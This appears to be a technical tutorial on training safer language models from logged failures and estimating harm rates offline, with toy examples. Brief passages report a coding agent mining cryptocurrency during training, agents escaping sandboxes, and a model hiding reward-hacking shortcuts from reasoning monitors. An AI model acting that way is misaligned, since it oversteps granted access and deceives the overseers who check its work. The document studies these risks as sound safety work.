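# Learning from recorded model failures without generating new unsafe outputs

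## What it means to learn from recorded failures

Learning from recorded failures means training a safer language model on stored cases in which a model responded badly. Companies that run language models usually keep logs of users' prompts and the model's responses, often with a judgement on each response from a human reviewer or an automatic checker. In the bad cases, the model may have explained how to make something dangerous, insulted a user, or, if it could run code, deleted a file that nobody asked it to touch. In the strict form of this method, the model trains only on the stored cases and generates no new responses while it learns, so training produces no new harmful text or actions.

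The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives scores and adjusts itself to score better. Most of the vocabulary comes from that field.

### The terms, and a prompt with four responses

A *policy* is a model treated as a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. A *reward* r is the score given to a response. A *record* is one stored prompt, response and reward, ideally with the probability the model assigned to the response when generating it. A *recorded failure* is a record whose response was labelled harmful or otherwise unacceptable by a person or an automated checker.

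The *logging policy*, μ, is the model that produced the stored responses, together with its sampling settings and any filters between it and the user. The *target policy*, π, is the model that a developer wants to train or evaluate with those records. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls μ the "behavior policy" and allows that it may not be known exactly, which is often the case with old logs.

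A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose a prompt asks for something dangerous and only four responses are possible.

| Response | Content | Probability under μ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Refusal with safe help | 0.50 | +1 |
| B | Bare refusal | 0.30 | +1 |
| H1 | Common harmful answer | 0.19 | −1 |
| H2 | Rare harmful answer | 0.01 | −1 |

The harm rate of μ is 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.20, and its average reward is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. A log of 1,000 records would contain about 200 failures, about 190 of them H1. S and B earn the same reward, although most users would rather have S. The developer wants a π whose harm rate is well below 0.20.

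Data are *on-policy* when the responses come from the current version of the model being trained, and *off-policy* when they come from an earlier version or another model. *Offline* training uses a fixed set of records and samples no new responses. People confuse off-policy with offline training, but as Levine and colleagues explain, many off-policy methods keep collecting data by running each new version of the policy and adding its experience to the dataset. In offline training, the dataset never changes, and the policy is deployed only after training ends.

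### Two training loops

The ordinary way to train a language model by reinforcement learning is a cycle of generating, scoring and updating. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, break it down roughly like this:

1. The current model samples several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A program, a second model or a person scores every response.
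3. The trainer turns the scores into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each response did than some baseline, and raises or lowers the responses' probabilities accordingly.
4. The updated model samples the next batch.

In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used version of this cycle, a response's advantage is its reward minus the average for its group, with the difference divided by the group's standard deviation. If the model answers the toy prompt five times and one answer is H1, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so each safe answer gets an advantage of +0.5 and H1 gets −2. If all five answers are safe, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. The loop can therefore penalise a failure only after the model produces it. H2 has a probability of 0.01, so producing it once takes about a hundred samples on average,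 and more as the model improves.

Training on a fixed log replaces the first two steps:

1. The trainer draws a batch of stored records, rewards included.
2. It feeds each stored response to the current model token by token and reads off the probability the model assigns to it. This is *teacher forcing*, and it generates no text.
3. It computes a loss from those probabilities and the stored rewards, and updates the model.
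4. It goes back to the same log for the next batch.

*Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) applied an update rule from online reinforcement learning to an existing archive of human-written Python programs. The programs were in groups of four, each with at least one correct and one incorrect program. Rewards ranged from +1 for passing all tests to −1 for code that did not compile. With the best variant of the method, the share of competition-level problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at the first attempt rose from 1.42% to 2.67%. The model did not improve on a set of simple problems, where it already solved 64.4%. A broken program is a mild sort of failure, but a safety team would use the same set-up.

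Offline training on saved responses can fail even when it repeats the updates of an online run. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved every response from an online run on mathematics problems, then restarted from the same initial model and applied the same updates to the same responses in the same order. Accuracy rose at first, then fell to nearly zero by step 100. Importance weights, which later sections explain, correct for the mismatch between the model that produced the responses and the model being trained. Using them delayed the sharp drop until about step 600.

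Their explanation is that the baseline cancels out on average when a model learns from its own samples, but not when the samples come from a slightly different model. In that case, the baseline pushes the learner further from the model that produced the data, so a small numerical discrepancy can grow with each update.

In the toy prompt, the training push against a harmful response also fades online but not offline. Subtracting the average reward of 0.60 gives each safe response an advantage of +0.4 and each harmful one an advantage of −1.6. We can treat the model as four adjustable scores, one per response, which a standard formula (the softmax) converts into probabilities. Online, the downward push on H1's score is its current probability times the size of its advantage. The push starts at 0.19 × 1.6, or about 0.30, and shrinks as H1 becomes rare. Offline, H1 still makes up 19 of every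 100 records whatever the new model learns, so the push stays at about 0.30 throughout training.

Sheng and colleagues did find a replay method that works. They trained the model to make every archived response more likely, right or wrong, ignoring the rewards. With one such update per batch, its scores differed from the online run's by an average of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. But their archive came from a model that was improving as the responses were recorded, so copying its late responses meant copying a good model. A log of failures from a single unsafe model lacks this advantage. A model that fits records from μ perfectly will reproduce μ, including its harm rate of 0.20. To do better than μ, training has to use the reward labels, and most of the difficulty lies in how to use them.

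### What the constraint covers

"Without generating unsafe outputs" mainly describes the training run. The recorded failures already happened, and training on them doesn't undo any harm they caused. The text of H1 is also still in the log, where anyone with access can read it, so a collection of a model's worst answers needs tighter security than most training data.

Some material is illegal to store as well as to generate. In the UK, creating or possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime even when AI made them, and so is possessing written guidance on abusing children, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. The Act lets ministers permit chosen organisations to hold models built to make such images for purposes such as testing. For everyone else, training offline doesn't avoid the problem, because keeping the log would be illegal.

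The trained model will still produce text, some of which may be harmful. Offline training is meant to lower the rate of harmful outputs, but it does not by itself show that the rate has fallen. Some checks that could show this, such as replaying old conversations through the new model, involve generating new outputs.

A training method could count as offline in the usual sense and still make a language model write harmful answers. Some of the off-policy methods that Levine and colleagues describe take a stored situation, sample an action from the new policy, and use a learned value function to estimate how good that action would be. This is harmless for a robot, because the arm never moves. But a language model's action is the text itself, so sampling one could produce a harmful answer on every pass. The constraint here is stricter, requiring the model in training to score stored text without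 generating any.

### The 2020 dialogue experiment

An early version of the idea addressed a different worry, that users would teach chatbots to be vile. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) wanted chatbots to learn from real conversations without repeating what happened to Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, which was withdrawn within a day of its launch after it began to produce offensive messages. They therefore collected the conversations first and trained on them afterwards. They put a varied set of dialogue models online and recorded 46,061 pairs of user input and bot reply. After removing profanity, one-character messages and invalid inputs, they trained on the fixed set of 45,179 that remained. The rewards came mostly from signs in the conversation, such as whether the user laughed or sounded pleased.

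When a standard reward-maximising method rewarded the bot for asking questions, the bot asked almost nothing else, in barely coherent sentences, because the log didn't show how people would react to such replies. To keep the bot close to an ordinary language model, Jaques and colleagues added a penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Eighty people chatted with the bots and rated them on five qualities. In a comparison of training methods, the better of two penalised versions scored 12.18 in total, against 8.70 for the unpenalised method. Other penalised bots were each trained on a single reward, and the one trained not to repeat itself scored highest among them, at 15.48. The plain language model, which had no reinforcement learning, scored 16.03. Jaques and colleagues suspected that the small dataset had narrowed the range of the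 bots trained with reinforcement learning, whose conversations were more repetitive.

That is a sobering start for offline training, though the models were small by today's standards. Jaques and colleagues protected the bot by deleting the profanity. Learning from recorded failures differs in an important way, because it means keeping the bad records and training on what is wrong with them.

### Is the constraint worth accepting?

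The case for learning from recorded failures instead of generating new ones is strongest for *agents*, models that run code or use tools, because sampling an action from an agent can mean carrying it out. *Let It Flow (2025)* describes a coding agent that, during training and without being prompted, opened a connection from the company's servers to an outside machine and used the servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency.

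The usual response to the risk of generating new unsafe outputs is better containment. *What Broke & Why (2026)*, a practical guide, requires web agents to train against a copy of the site or a mock system, never the live one. The coding set-up in *Agent Lightning v1.0 (2026)* blocks outgoing network traffic except to listed services. In *Avalon-M1 (2026)*, agents killed processes and moved system libraries inside their sandbox, but each time they only ended their own session, and the developers found no case of an agent obtaining credentials. The developers also found many weaknesses in the environment by watching sampled attempts, before any code review had caught them. This is a real argument against giving up sampling, since a model's attempts at shortcuts are a good way to find such weaknesses.

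All of this depends on the sandbox containing the agent. *CheatBench (2026)* cites recent incidents and tests across the industry in which trained agents broke out of sandboxes and attacked outside systems. Sampling is probably fine if a developer can imitate the agent's tools faithfully and seal them off. But learning from old records is safer if the only realistic environment is the live one, or if the agent is skilled enough at breaking into systems to be good at escaping a sandbox.

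It is hard to name anyone who is harmed when a model generates ordinary offensive text, such as an insult, on a closed server, a program scores it and the server deletes it. But people may be harmed if they do the scoring. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that outsourced workers had done this kind of work to make ChatGPT less toxic. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at one company and found about a quarter in moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing material daily scored about 4.5 points worse on a 40-point scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The survey cannot establish that the exposure caused the distress, and half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

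Provoking harmful output may be worse for people than reading it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers who play an abuser or an extremist to draw out bad responses actively help create them, and it cites reports of guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. Reusing old records spares people from having to provoke new harmful output and read it for labelling. It doesn't help those who labelled the original records, and it saves no human labelling if an automatic scorer would have labelled the new output anyway.

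Dangerous technical content falls in between. Working instructions for a weapon are hazardous as text, even if no one acts on them immediately, and a new sample might contain a method that the log does not. A closed server helps only to the extent that it prevents leaks. Avoiding new unsafe outputs therefore seems well worth the drawbacks here, provided that the developer guards the log as closely as it would guard new samples.

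Learning from recorded failures of any kind saves the time needed to sample new responses. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which sampling took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time of a training step. Their own figures were 49% on ordinary workloads and 58% on ones with longer reasoning. The share grows with the length of the responses, so reusing records saves a lot of time when training an agent on hour-long tasks, but may save little when teaching a chatbot to refuse in two sentences.

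## What the records must contain, and the assumptions behind them

A chat log used for billing, debugging and complaints needs only the prompt, the response and the time. To learn from the log, the developer also has to know how likely each response was when the model gave it, who labelled it, and by what rule.

### The fields of a usable record

| Field | What to store | What goes wrong without it |
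|---|---|---|
| Context | System prompt, earlier turns, retrieved documents, tool results, and any facts about the user that affected the reply or the label | One visible prompt covers several different situations, and a response that was harmful in one of them counts against it in all |
| Response | The exact tokens, including written reasoning | The same text can split into tokens in several ways, so the trainer may score a sequence the model never produced |
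| Propensity | The log-probability of each token as the server sampled it | The developer has to reconstruct it, and the errors multiply along the response |
| Model version | Weights and serving software | Records from safer and less safe models get mixed |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and truncation | Nobody can tell which responses were impossible |
| Filters | Each filter, and what it blocked or replaced | The model looks safer than it was |
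| Label | The score and the written rule behind it | Nobody can check the score or update it |
| Labeller | The person, or the judge model with its version and prompt | One labeller's habitual mistakes stay hidden |
| Dates | When the model responded and when the labeller judged | Labels made under old and new safety rules get mixed |
| Route into the log | Random sample, complaint or automatic flag, with the chance of selection | Nobody can calculate a rate |

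Some of these fields can substitute for others. A developer that still has the old model's weights and settings can recover a missing propensity by teacher forcing with that model. This isn't possible if the developer has deleted the model, or rented it from a provider that doesn't release probabilities.

The developer then has to estimate the propensities. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) fitted classifiers to logs from a health coach that ran on a rented model, to estimate how likely the coach had been to choose each tool and each style of reply. The estimated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.157 for tools and 0.050 for style. If a choice's true propensity were 0.20, an error of 0.157 would put the estimate at about 0.36 or 0.04. The importance ratio, which divides by the propensity,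 would then be roughly half or nearly five times its true value. The coach had only four tool options and two styles, whereas a language model chooses between thousands of tokens at every step.

The same logs show why facts about the user belong in the context. Of the four policies that Ozolcer and Bae compared, always using a tool had the highest estimated average reward, but it did worse than never using one for users with low health literacy and high self-confidence. Without those two traits in the record, only the average would have been visible. The pilot had seven users in four groups, so it illustrates the point but is weak evidence about health coaching.

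### Three assumptions

Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, wrote down how such logs arise in a system that picks an instruction for a language model and records the user's reaction. Without the instruction step, the probability of a record is

p(x) · μ(y|x) · p(r|x, y).

A user sends the context x, the old model answers with y according to its logging policy μ, and a labeller or user supplies the reward r. Replacing the old model with a new one ideally changes only the policy, from μ to π. The log contains rewards only for the old model's responses, so any conclusion we draw from it about the new model depends on the distribution of contexts and the way responses are rewarded staying the same.

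Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, state the standard assumptions for recommender systems, which choose items to show to users. Applied to language models, they are:

1. *Consistency.* The reward depends only on the recorded context and response. Write r(y) for the reward that response y would get in context x. Whenever the model gives y, the stored reward is r(y), whichever model gave it.
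2. *No hidden common cause* (unconfoundedness). Given x, the choice of response is independent of the rewards r(y). Nothing outside the record affects both.
3. *Overlap, with known propensities.* μ(y|x) > 0 wherever π(y|x) > 0, and the developer knows μ(y|x) for each stored response.

Douglas and colleagues satisfy the first two by construction, because their recommender picks items at random with probabilities that its designer sets. A language model also picks tokens at random, given everything in its context. Hidden causes therefore arise mainly when the record omits information that the model, its filters or the labeller had access to.

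Suppose many people ask how to get past a lock, and half of them have accounts that the company has flagged as suspicious. A router sends flagged accounts to a cautious model, which gives a detailed answer 10% of the time, and sends everyone else to a model that does so 80% of the time. Reviewers, who can see the flag, label 90% of detailed answers to flagged accounts as harmful, but only 5% of those to unflagged accounts. In the pooled log, 14% of detailed answers are labeled harmful. If a new model gave everyone a detailed answer, 47.5% would be. The log understates this rate by about a factor of three because the old system gave most of its detailed answers to unflagged accounts. Recording which accounts were flagged makes it possible to correct the error.

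The mix of prompts, p(x), can also change. Users who get more refusals may rephrase their requests or leave, and old logs don't show how they would react to a model they never used.

### How propensities go wrong

The toy prompt in the previous section had two safe responses, S and B, and two harmful ones, H1 and H2. Suppose their probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01 come from the raw model, before any sampling settings are applied. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, users see H1 in 9.6% of responses, about half the raw rate of 19%.

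Top-p truncation keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, and never samples the rest. If each toy response were a single token, top-p at 0.95 would remove H2. It would then have no chance of appearing in the log, despite its raw probability of 0.01. Truncation also makes each surviving token more likely, by a factor of up to 1/0.95. This is only about 5% for one token, but over a 200-token response the true propensity can be up to 28,500 times the raw one. Because truncation rules out some responses entirely, the overlap assumption fails for any new model that can produce them. A later section covers how this affects learning.

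Deterministic decoding always picks the most likely token. On the toy prompt, it would fill the log with copies of S, each with a propensity of 1, so the log would have no information about the other three responses. On a prompt where the most likely answer is harmful, every record would be a failure. Replies would still vary between similar prompts, but only because the prompts are worded differently, and the wording may also affect the label.

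Companies update their models often, so one log may mix several versions. Suppose half of 1,000 records come from an old version that gives H1 19% of the time, and half from a new version that gives it 1% of the time. The log will hold about 95 + 5 = 100 copies of H1. A developer who assumes the new version produced every record will estimate that it gives H1 10% of the time, which is ten times the true rate.

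Filters have the opposite effect. If a filter discards 90% of harmful responses before they reach the log, 1,000 generated responses leave 800 safe records and 20 harmful ones, a harm rate of 2.4%. That rate is correct for the replies users received, but the model's own rate was 20%. A filter that substitutes a stock refusal also distorts the log, which then records a refusal the model didn't write. Logging the blocked response, with a note that the filter stopped it, is better. Blocked responses are probably the best recorded failures to have, since no user saw them.

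Even with the right model and settings, recomputed token probabilities may not match the originals. Serving software often uses lower-precision arithmetic than training software and groups requests differently, so the same weights give slightly different probabilities. If the two log-probabilities differ by 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens, the probability of the whole response is typically off by a factor of about 1.4 when the errors are random and independent, and by about 22,000 when they all have the same sign. It is safest to store the probability that the server used when it sampled each token, and to compute the new model's probabilities on the same software.

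### A log of nothing but failures

Safety teams often keep only the bad cases, such as complaints, incident reports and successful attacks. This is selection on the outcome, and it makes the harm rate impossible to recover. Suppose one model fails 200 times in 1,000 conversations and another fails 200 times in a million. If both developers keep only the failures, the two logs may be identical, though the rates are 20% and 0.02%. Mathematically, keeping only harmful records divides each record's probability by Pr(harm), which is the harm rate the developer wants to know.

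Adding up the stored propensities of the recorded failures gives the harm rate only in toy cases. The toy prompt has two harmful responses, H1 and H2, and their propensities add up to its harm rate of 0.20. A real prompt has an enormous number of possible harmful responses, and a log contains only a few of them, so the sum would be far below the true rate.

A random sample of ordinary traffic lets the developer estimate the overall failure rate, which user reports alone can't provide. Suppose a service handled a million conversations and users reported 5,000 genuine failures. The developer picks 2,000 conversations at random, has people label them, and finds 40 harmful ones. The estimated harm rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4% to 2.6%. That implies about 20,000 failures in total, of which users reported about a quarter.

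The developer can combine the two sources as long as each record shows how it got into the log. About 10 of the 40 sampled failures should also be among the reported ones. The other 30 each represent 500 conversations, because the sample took one in 500, which gives 15,000 unreported failures. Each of the 5,000 reported failures counts once, so the total is again 20,000.

A simple random sample works poorly when failures are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance of containing no harmful ones. The developer could instead label one in ten of the conversations that an automatic checker flags and one in 1,000 of the rest. Labeling some unflagged conversations is the only way to find out what the checker misses.

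Failure-only logs also cause problems in training. If every reward is −1, subtracting the average leaves no training signal. Methods that don't subtract an average can make the recorded failures less likely, but the records contain no examples of better answers. A trainer also can't tell from these logs whether a topic is dangerous or just popular. If most of the failures concern medicines, the model may learn to refuse every question about medicines. Ordinary traffic would have included thousands of good answers to such questions.

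### Errors in the stored reward

When failures are rare, many of the responses flagged by even an accurate judge are safe. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If 20% of responses are harmful, it flags 19.6% of all responses, and most of those are harmful. If only 1% are harmful, it flags 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of those are safe. A later section covers how to correct a trained classifier for these labelling errors. It can help if the records name the labeller and include a subset that careful people have checked.

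In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) tried to make labels easier to check. A language model records ten facts about each prompt and response, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn these facts into a verdict, and a fixed ranking of verdicts determines which of two responses is better. They could recompute all 465 of their labels from the stored facts without running the language model again.

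But a label that anyone can reproduce may still be wrong. Six people annotated 200 prompts for comparison with the model's labels. In 43 cases, the model labelled a prompt as requesting step-by-step instructions when most annotators did not, and it never made the opposite mistake. On a sensitive topic, the rules count a helpful answer to such a request as harmful and a refusal as justified, so this error favours refusing too much. For eight prompts, the model wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of returning usable facts. All eight were among the 22 prompts marked as harmful requests about self-harm, so the model failed on more than a third of one of the most serious categories despite an overall success rate of 96%.

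Lyu and Rahmani also had the same language model judge the responses directly, as an ordinary AI judge would. On 443 pairs of responses, the judge reversed 93 (21%) of the rule-based labels. They then trained a 12-billion-parameter model on those pairs, once with each set of labels. When trained on the judge's labels, the model refused 45.6% of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, compared with 40.5% when trained on the rule-based labels. It refused about 85% of toxic prompts in both cases. These results show that changing the labeller can alter the trained model's behaviour even when the stored responses stay the same. They aren't a fair comparison of the two methods, because the rule-based method selected the pairs and the refusal counts come from pattern-matching on the start of each response.

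Missing feedback also causes errors, because it is rarely missing at random. In the health-coach logs, users rated 280 of 350 turns. Ozolcer and Bae could partly predict which turns would get a rating and used those predictions to correct their satisfaction estimates. This correction works only if the recorded features explain who gives ratings. The problem is worse in safety logs, since a user who asks for dangerous instructions and gets them has no reason to complain. Treating silence as approval would count some of the most serious failures as successes.

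Labels also go out of date. If a company bans answers about lock-picking until June and then allows them, the same answer may have a reward of −1 in May and +1 in July. A trainer who pools the two gives the model contradictory rewards. If the records include dates and the written rule, the developer can find the old labels and redo them. Relabeling takes less work when the records also store facts about each response. Lyu and Rahmani, for example, record whether a response contains warnings, which none of their eight rules uses but a later rule could. If the new policy depends on something nobody recorded, someone has to read the responses again.

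The most worrying errors occur when a label covers only the failures that are easy to see. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a case from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed an existing small run, not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of putting training pressure directly on a model's written reasoning. It looked for shortcuts, which are ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct pressure caused the drop.

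This run was online, so the model kept producing new responses and could find silent shortcuts that earned reward. A fixed log removes that feedback loop, but its labels may already treat silent shortcuts as good work. Suppose a log holds 100 shortcuts and the labeller finds them by reading the reasoning. At the rate Google measured at the start of its run, about 11 would be silent, and the labeller would mark those as good work. Training would then make the other 89 less likely and the 11 silent ones more likely. It is safer to label the outcome, for instance by checking whether the code really solves the problem, and to store the reasoning without scoring it.

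### Choosing what to log

A developer who is still collecting records can choose the logging policy. Douglas and colleagues worked out which policy gives the most accurate estimate of a new policy's average reward. Their results come from theory and simulations of recommender systems, with rewards of 0 or 1.

They found a trade-off between reward and coverage. The log should concentrate on actions that often earn a reward, because those contribute most to the random error. It should also cover whatever the target policy might do, because an action that never appears in the log introduces a bias that more data cannot remove. If the designer knows the target policy and each action's chance of a reward, the best logging probability is proportional to

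π(y|x) · √(chance that y earns a reward).

In one example, users accept one item 90% of the time and another 10%. If the target policy shows the popular item 90% of the time, the best logging policy shows it about 96% of the time. If the target policy shows it 10% of the time, the best logging policy shows it 25% of the time. A good logging policy can save a lot of data. In a simulation with 10,000 possible items, 1,000 records from such a policy were as useful as 100,000 from one that chose items uniformly at random.

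When nothing is known about the target or the rewards, choosing uniformly is safest in the worst case. For a language model, the nearest practical equivalent is raising the temperature. On the toy prompt, a temperature of 2 would raise H2 from 1% to 5.6% of responses, so the log would cover this rare failure better. It would also raise the total harm rate from 20% to 30%, and if the log comes from a live service, users would receive those extra harmful answers.

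Following the formula leads to very different choices depending on what counts as a reward. Suppose 5% of the target's responses are of a risky kind, and 90% of those are harmful. The rest are ordinary, and 1% of those are harmful. The true harm rate is then 5.45%. The developer can score harm as 1 and estimate the harm rate directly, or score safety as 1, estimate the safe share and subtract it from one. The table shows what it takes to estimate the harm rate with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points when the formula is applied each way.

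| Logging policy | Share of risky responses | Records needed | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 5% | 2,980 | 162 |
| Best when harm scores 1 | 33% | 1,000 | 306 |
| Best when safety scores 1 | 1.6% | 1,710 | 42 |

Scoring harm as 1 needs the fewest records, but it gets them by deliberately producing harmful responses. Scoring safety as 1 needs about 70% more records, but a safety team has good reason to prefer it because it produces about a seventh as many harmful outputs. It is also less harmful and more precise than running the target itself.

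Whether harm or safety is scored as 1 also matters if the developer refuses to log any responses of the risky kind. If harm is scored as 1, the missing responses add nothing to the harm estimate, which falls to a dangerously low 0.95%. If safety is scored as 1, the missing responses add no safety, so they count as entirely harmful. The harm estimate is then 5.95%, which is slightly too high but doesn't require logging any risky responses.

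All this assumes the developer already has a good idea of which responses are harmful. Douglas and colleagues found that noisy reward predictions make the estimates less precise, and they recommend pulling uncertain predictions towards the average for the context. Noise is more serious when the outcome is harm, because if a classifier mistakes a dangerous kind of answer for a safe one, the logging policy will produce more of it.

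A language model's responses are also too numerous to set their probabilities one by one. Kiyohara and colleagues studied a more practical set-up, in which the system picks one of a limited number of instructions with a known probability and an unchanged language model writes the reply. A developer could use several instructions that all lead to acceptable behaviour, such as a bare refusal, a refusal with safe help, or a general explanation without dangerous detail. The developer could then learn from the log which instruction produces the replies users find most helpful, with exact propensities for the choice of instruction. The log's examples of harmful replies would still have to come from accidental failures.

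## Estimating a new model's harm rate from old records

A developer who has trained a new model may want to know how often it will respond harmfully. Sampling and labelling thousands of its responses would measure this but would also produce new harmful text. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the harm rate from an older model's recorded responses. It can work well when the new model chooses among a few options or differs only slightly from the old one. It mostly fails for long free-form text, and the failure can be hard to notice.

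### Reweighting the old records

Let h be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, so the new model's harm rate is the average of h over its own responses, E_π[h]. The log contains the old model's responses, so a plain average of h gives the old model's rate. To correct this, we multiply each record by its importance ratio, or *weight*, w = π(y|x)/μ(y|x):

E_μ[w·h] = Σ_y μ(y|x) · (π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) · h(y) = Σ_y π(y|x) · h(y) = E_π[h].

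The old model's probability cancels, which leaves the new model's harm rate. The same steps work with any reward r in place of h. They require μ(y|x) > 0 for every harmful response that π can give, because a response that μ never gives drops out of the sum.

Averaging over the n records in the log gives the *inverse propensity* estimator:

V_IPS = (1/n) Σ_i w_i h_i.

The developer takes μ(y|x) from the stored propensity and computes π(y|x) by teacher forcing, so the calculation generates no text. The estimator is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over all the logs the old model might have produced. Its variance is (E_μ[w²h] − E_π[h]²)/n, so a few harmful responses with large weights can make a single estimate very inaccurate.

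For example, suppose that for the toy prompt from the first section, training has nearly eliminated the common harmful answer, H1, but has made the rare one, H2, eight times as likely.

| Response | Old model μ | New model π | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (refusal with safe help) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| B (bare refusal) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| H1 (common harmful answer) | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.105 |
| H2 (rare harmful answer) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 8 |

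The new model's true harm rate is 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10, half the old model's. Reweighting gives the same rate on average, since 0.19 × 0.105 + 0.01 × 8 = 0.10.

### When the log misses a rare response

A log of 100 records should contain one copy of H2, but it may easily contain none or several. The usual warning sign for unreliable weights is a low *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision:

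ESS = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i².

In the toy example, we expect it to be about 60% of the number of records. The table shows results for logs with 50 copies of S, 19 of H1, and varying numbers of H2, with B making up the rest.

| Copies of H2 | Chance | Estimated harm rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.02 | 84 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.10 | 60 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.18 | 50 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.26 or more | 44 or less |

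More than a third of logs have no H2, and the estimate from them is a fifth of the true rate. The effective sample size looks best in these logs because the one record with a large weight is missing. A standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.2% to 2.8%, far below the true 10%. Resampling the log (the *bootstrap*) doesn't give a better interval, since every resample also lacks H2.

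Effective sample size can also be misleading when the log does contain H2. The 100 old records have an effective sample size of 60, but for estimating harm they are only as useful as about 14 new samples, because the large weights fall on a harmful response. The formula for effective sample size uses only the weights, so the result doesn't depend on which responses are harmful.

The *self-normalised* estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

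V_SN = Σ_i w_i h_i / Σ_i w_i.

Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 and cancels any constant factor of error shared by all the propensities. It adds a bias that shrinks as 1/n, and the estimate's variance is roughly E_μ[w²(h − V)²]/n, where V is the true harm rate. μ must cover all the responses that π gives, including safe ones, because they all contribute to the denominator.

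Self-normalising does little to correct the estimate from a log without H2. The weights add up to 93 instead of 100, so the estimate is 2/93, or about 0.022. Using this estimate means assuming that the missing 7% of the new model's probability is about as harmless as the rest.

Estimating the safe share and subtracting it from one, as in the previous section, counts the missing probability as harmful instead. In the log without H2, the safe records have a total weight of 91, so the estimated harm rate is 1 − 0.91 = 0.09. This is close to the true 0.10, even though the log has no examples of the new model's main failure.

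The subtraction works because correct weights average 1 over many records, so checking that average is also a useful test of the propensities. *Advantage Matching* (2026) reports average weights that differed from 1 during training, when separate software served the responses, and attributes this to a mismatch between the model being trained and the one being sampled. The test can't reliably reveal a missing H2, though, because an average of 0.93 is within the normal variation for 100 records.

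### Predicting the missing labels

The *direct method* replaces the weights with a predictor. The developer fits a model ĥ(x, y) to the labelled records, then averages its predictions over the responses the new model would give:

V_DM = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_y π(y|x_i) · ĥ(x_i, y).

The direct method needs no propensities, and its variance is usually low because no record has a large weight. Its bias is the predictor's average error on the new model's responses, E_π[ĥ − h]. That error may be large because the predictor was trained on the old model's responses. If the predictor was not trained on H2 and assigns it a 50% chance of being harmful, the estimate is 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.06. Adding more copies of H1 to the log won't correct this error.

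Fitting a predictor also involves choices, such as the network's design and learning rate. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*. Developers use off-policy evaluation to choose a training method's settings, but then need another way to choose the evaluation's own settings.

The bigger problem for language models is that the direct method sums over all possible responses, and there are far too many to compute. In practice, the developer would sample responses from the new model and score those, but the method was supposed to avoid generating new responses. Without sampling, the direct method suits only systems that choose from a short list of responses.

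The *doubly robust* estimator combines the predictor with the weights. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, give the standard formula, which for harm is

V_DR = (1/n) Σ_i [ Σ_y π(y|x_i) · ĥ(x_i, y) + w_i (h_i − ĥ(x_i, y_i)) ].

The sum over y is the direct estimate. The last term finds the predictor's errors on the logged responses and reweights them to correct the estimate. If the developer's propensities are μ̂ instead of the true μ, the remaining bias is

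Σ_y π(y|x) · (ĥ − h) · (1 − μ/μ̂).

The bias is zero if either the predictor or the propensities are right, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. Its variance depends on w²(h − ĥ)² instead of w²h, so even a mediocre predictor helps. But the formula still includes the sum over all responses, and the correction can't fix the predictor's error on a response that isn't in the log.

The next table compares the methods on 100 records, using the predictor that gives H2 a 50% chance of being harmful. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies between logs.

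| Method | Average estimate | Standard error | Estimate if H2 is missing | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling 100 new samples | 0.10 | 0.03 | – | Generating new text |
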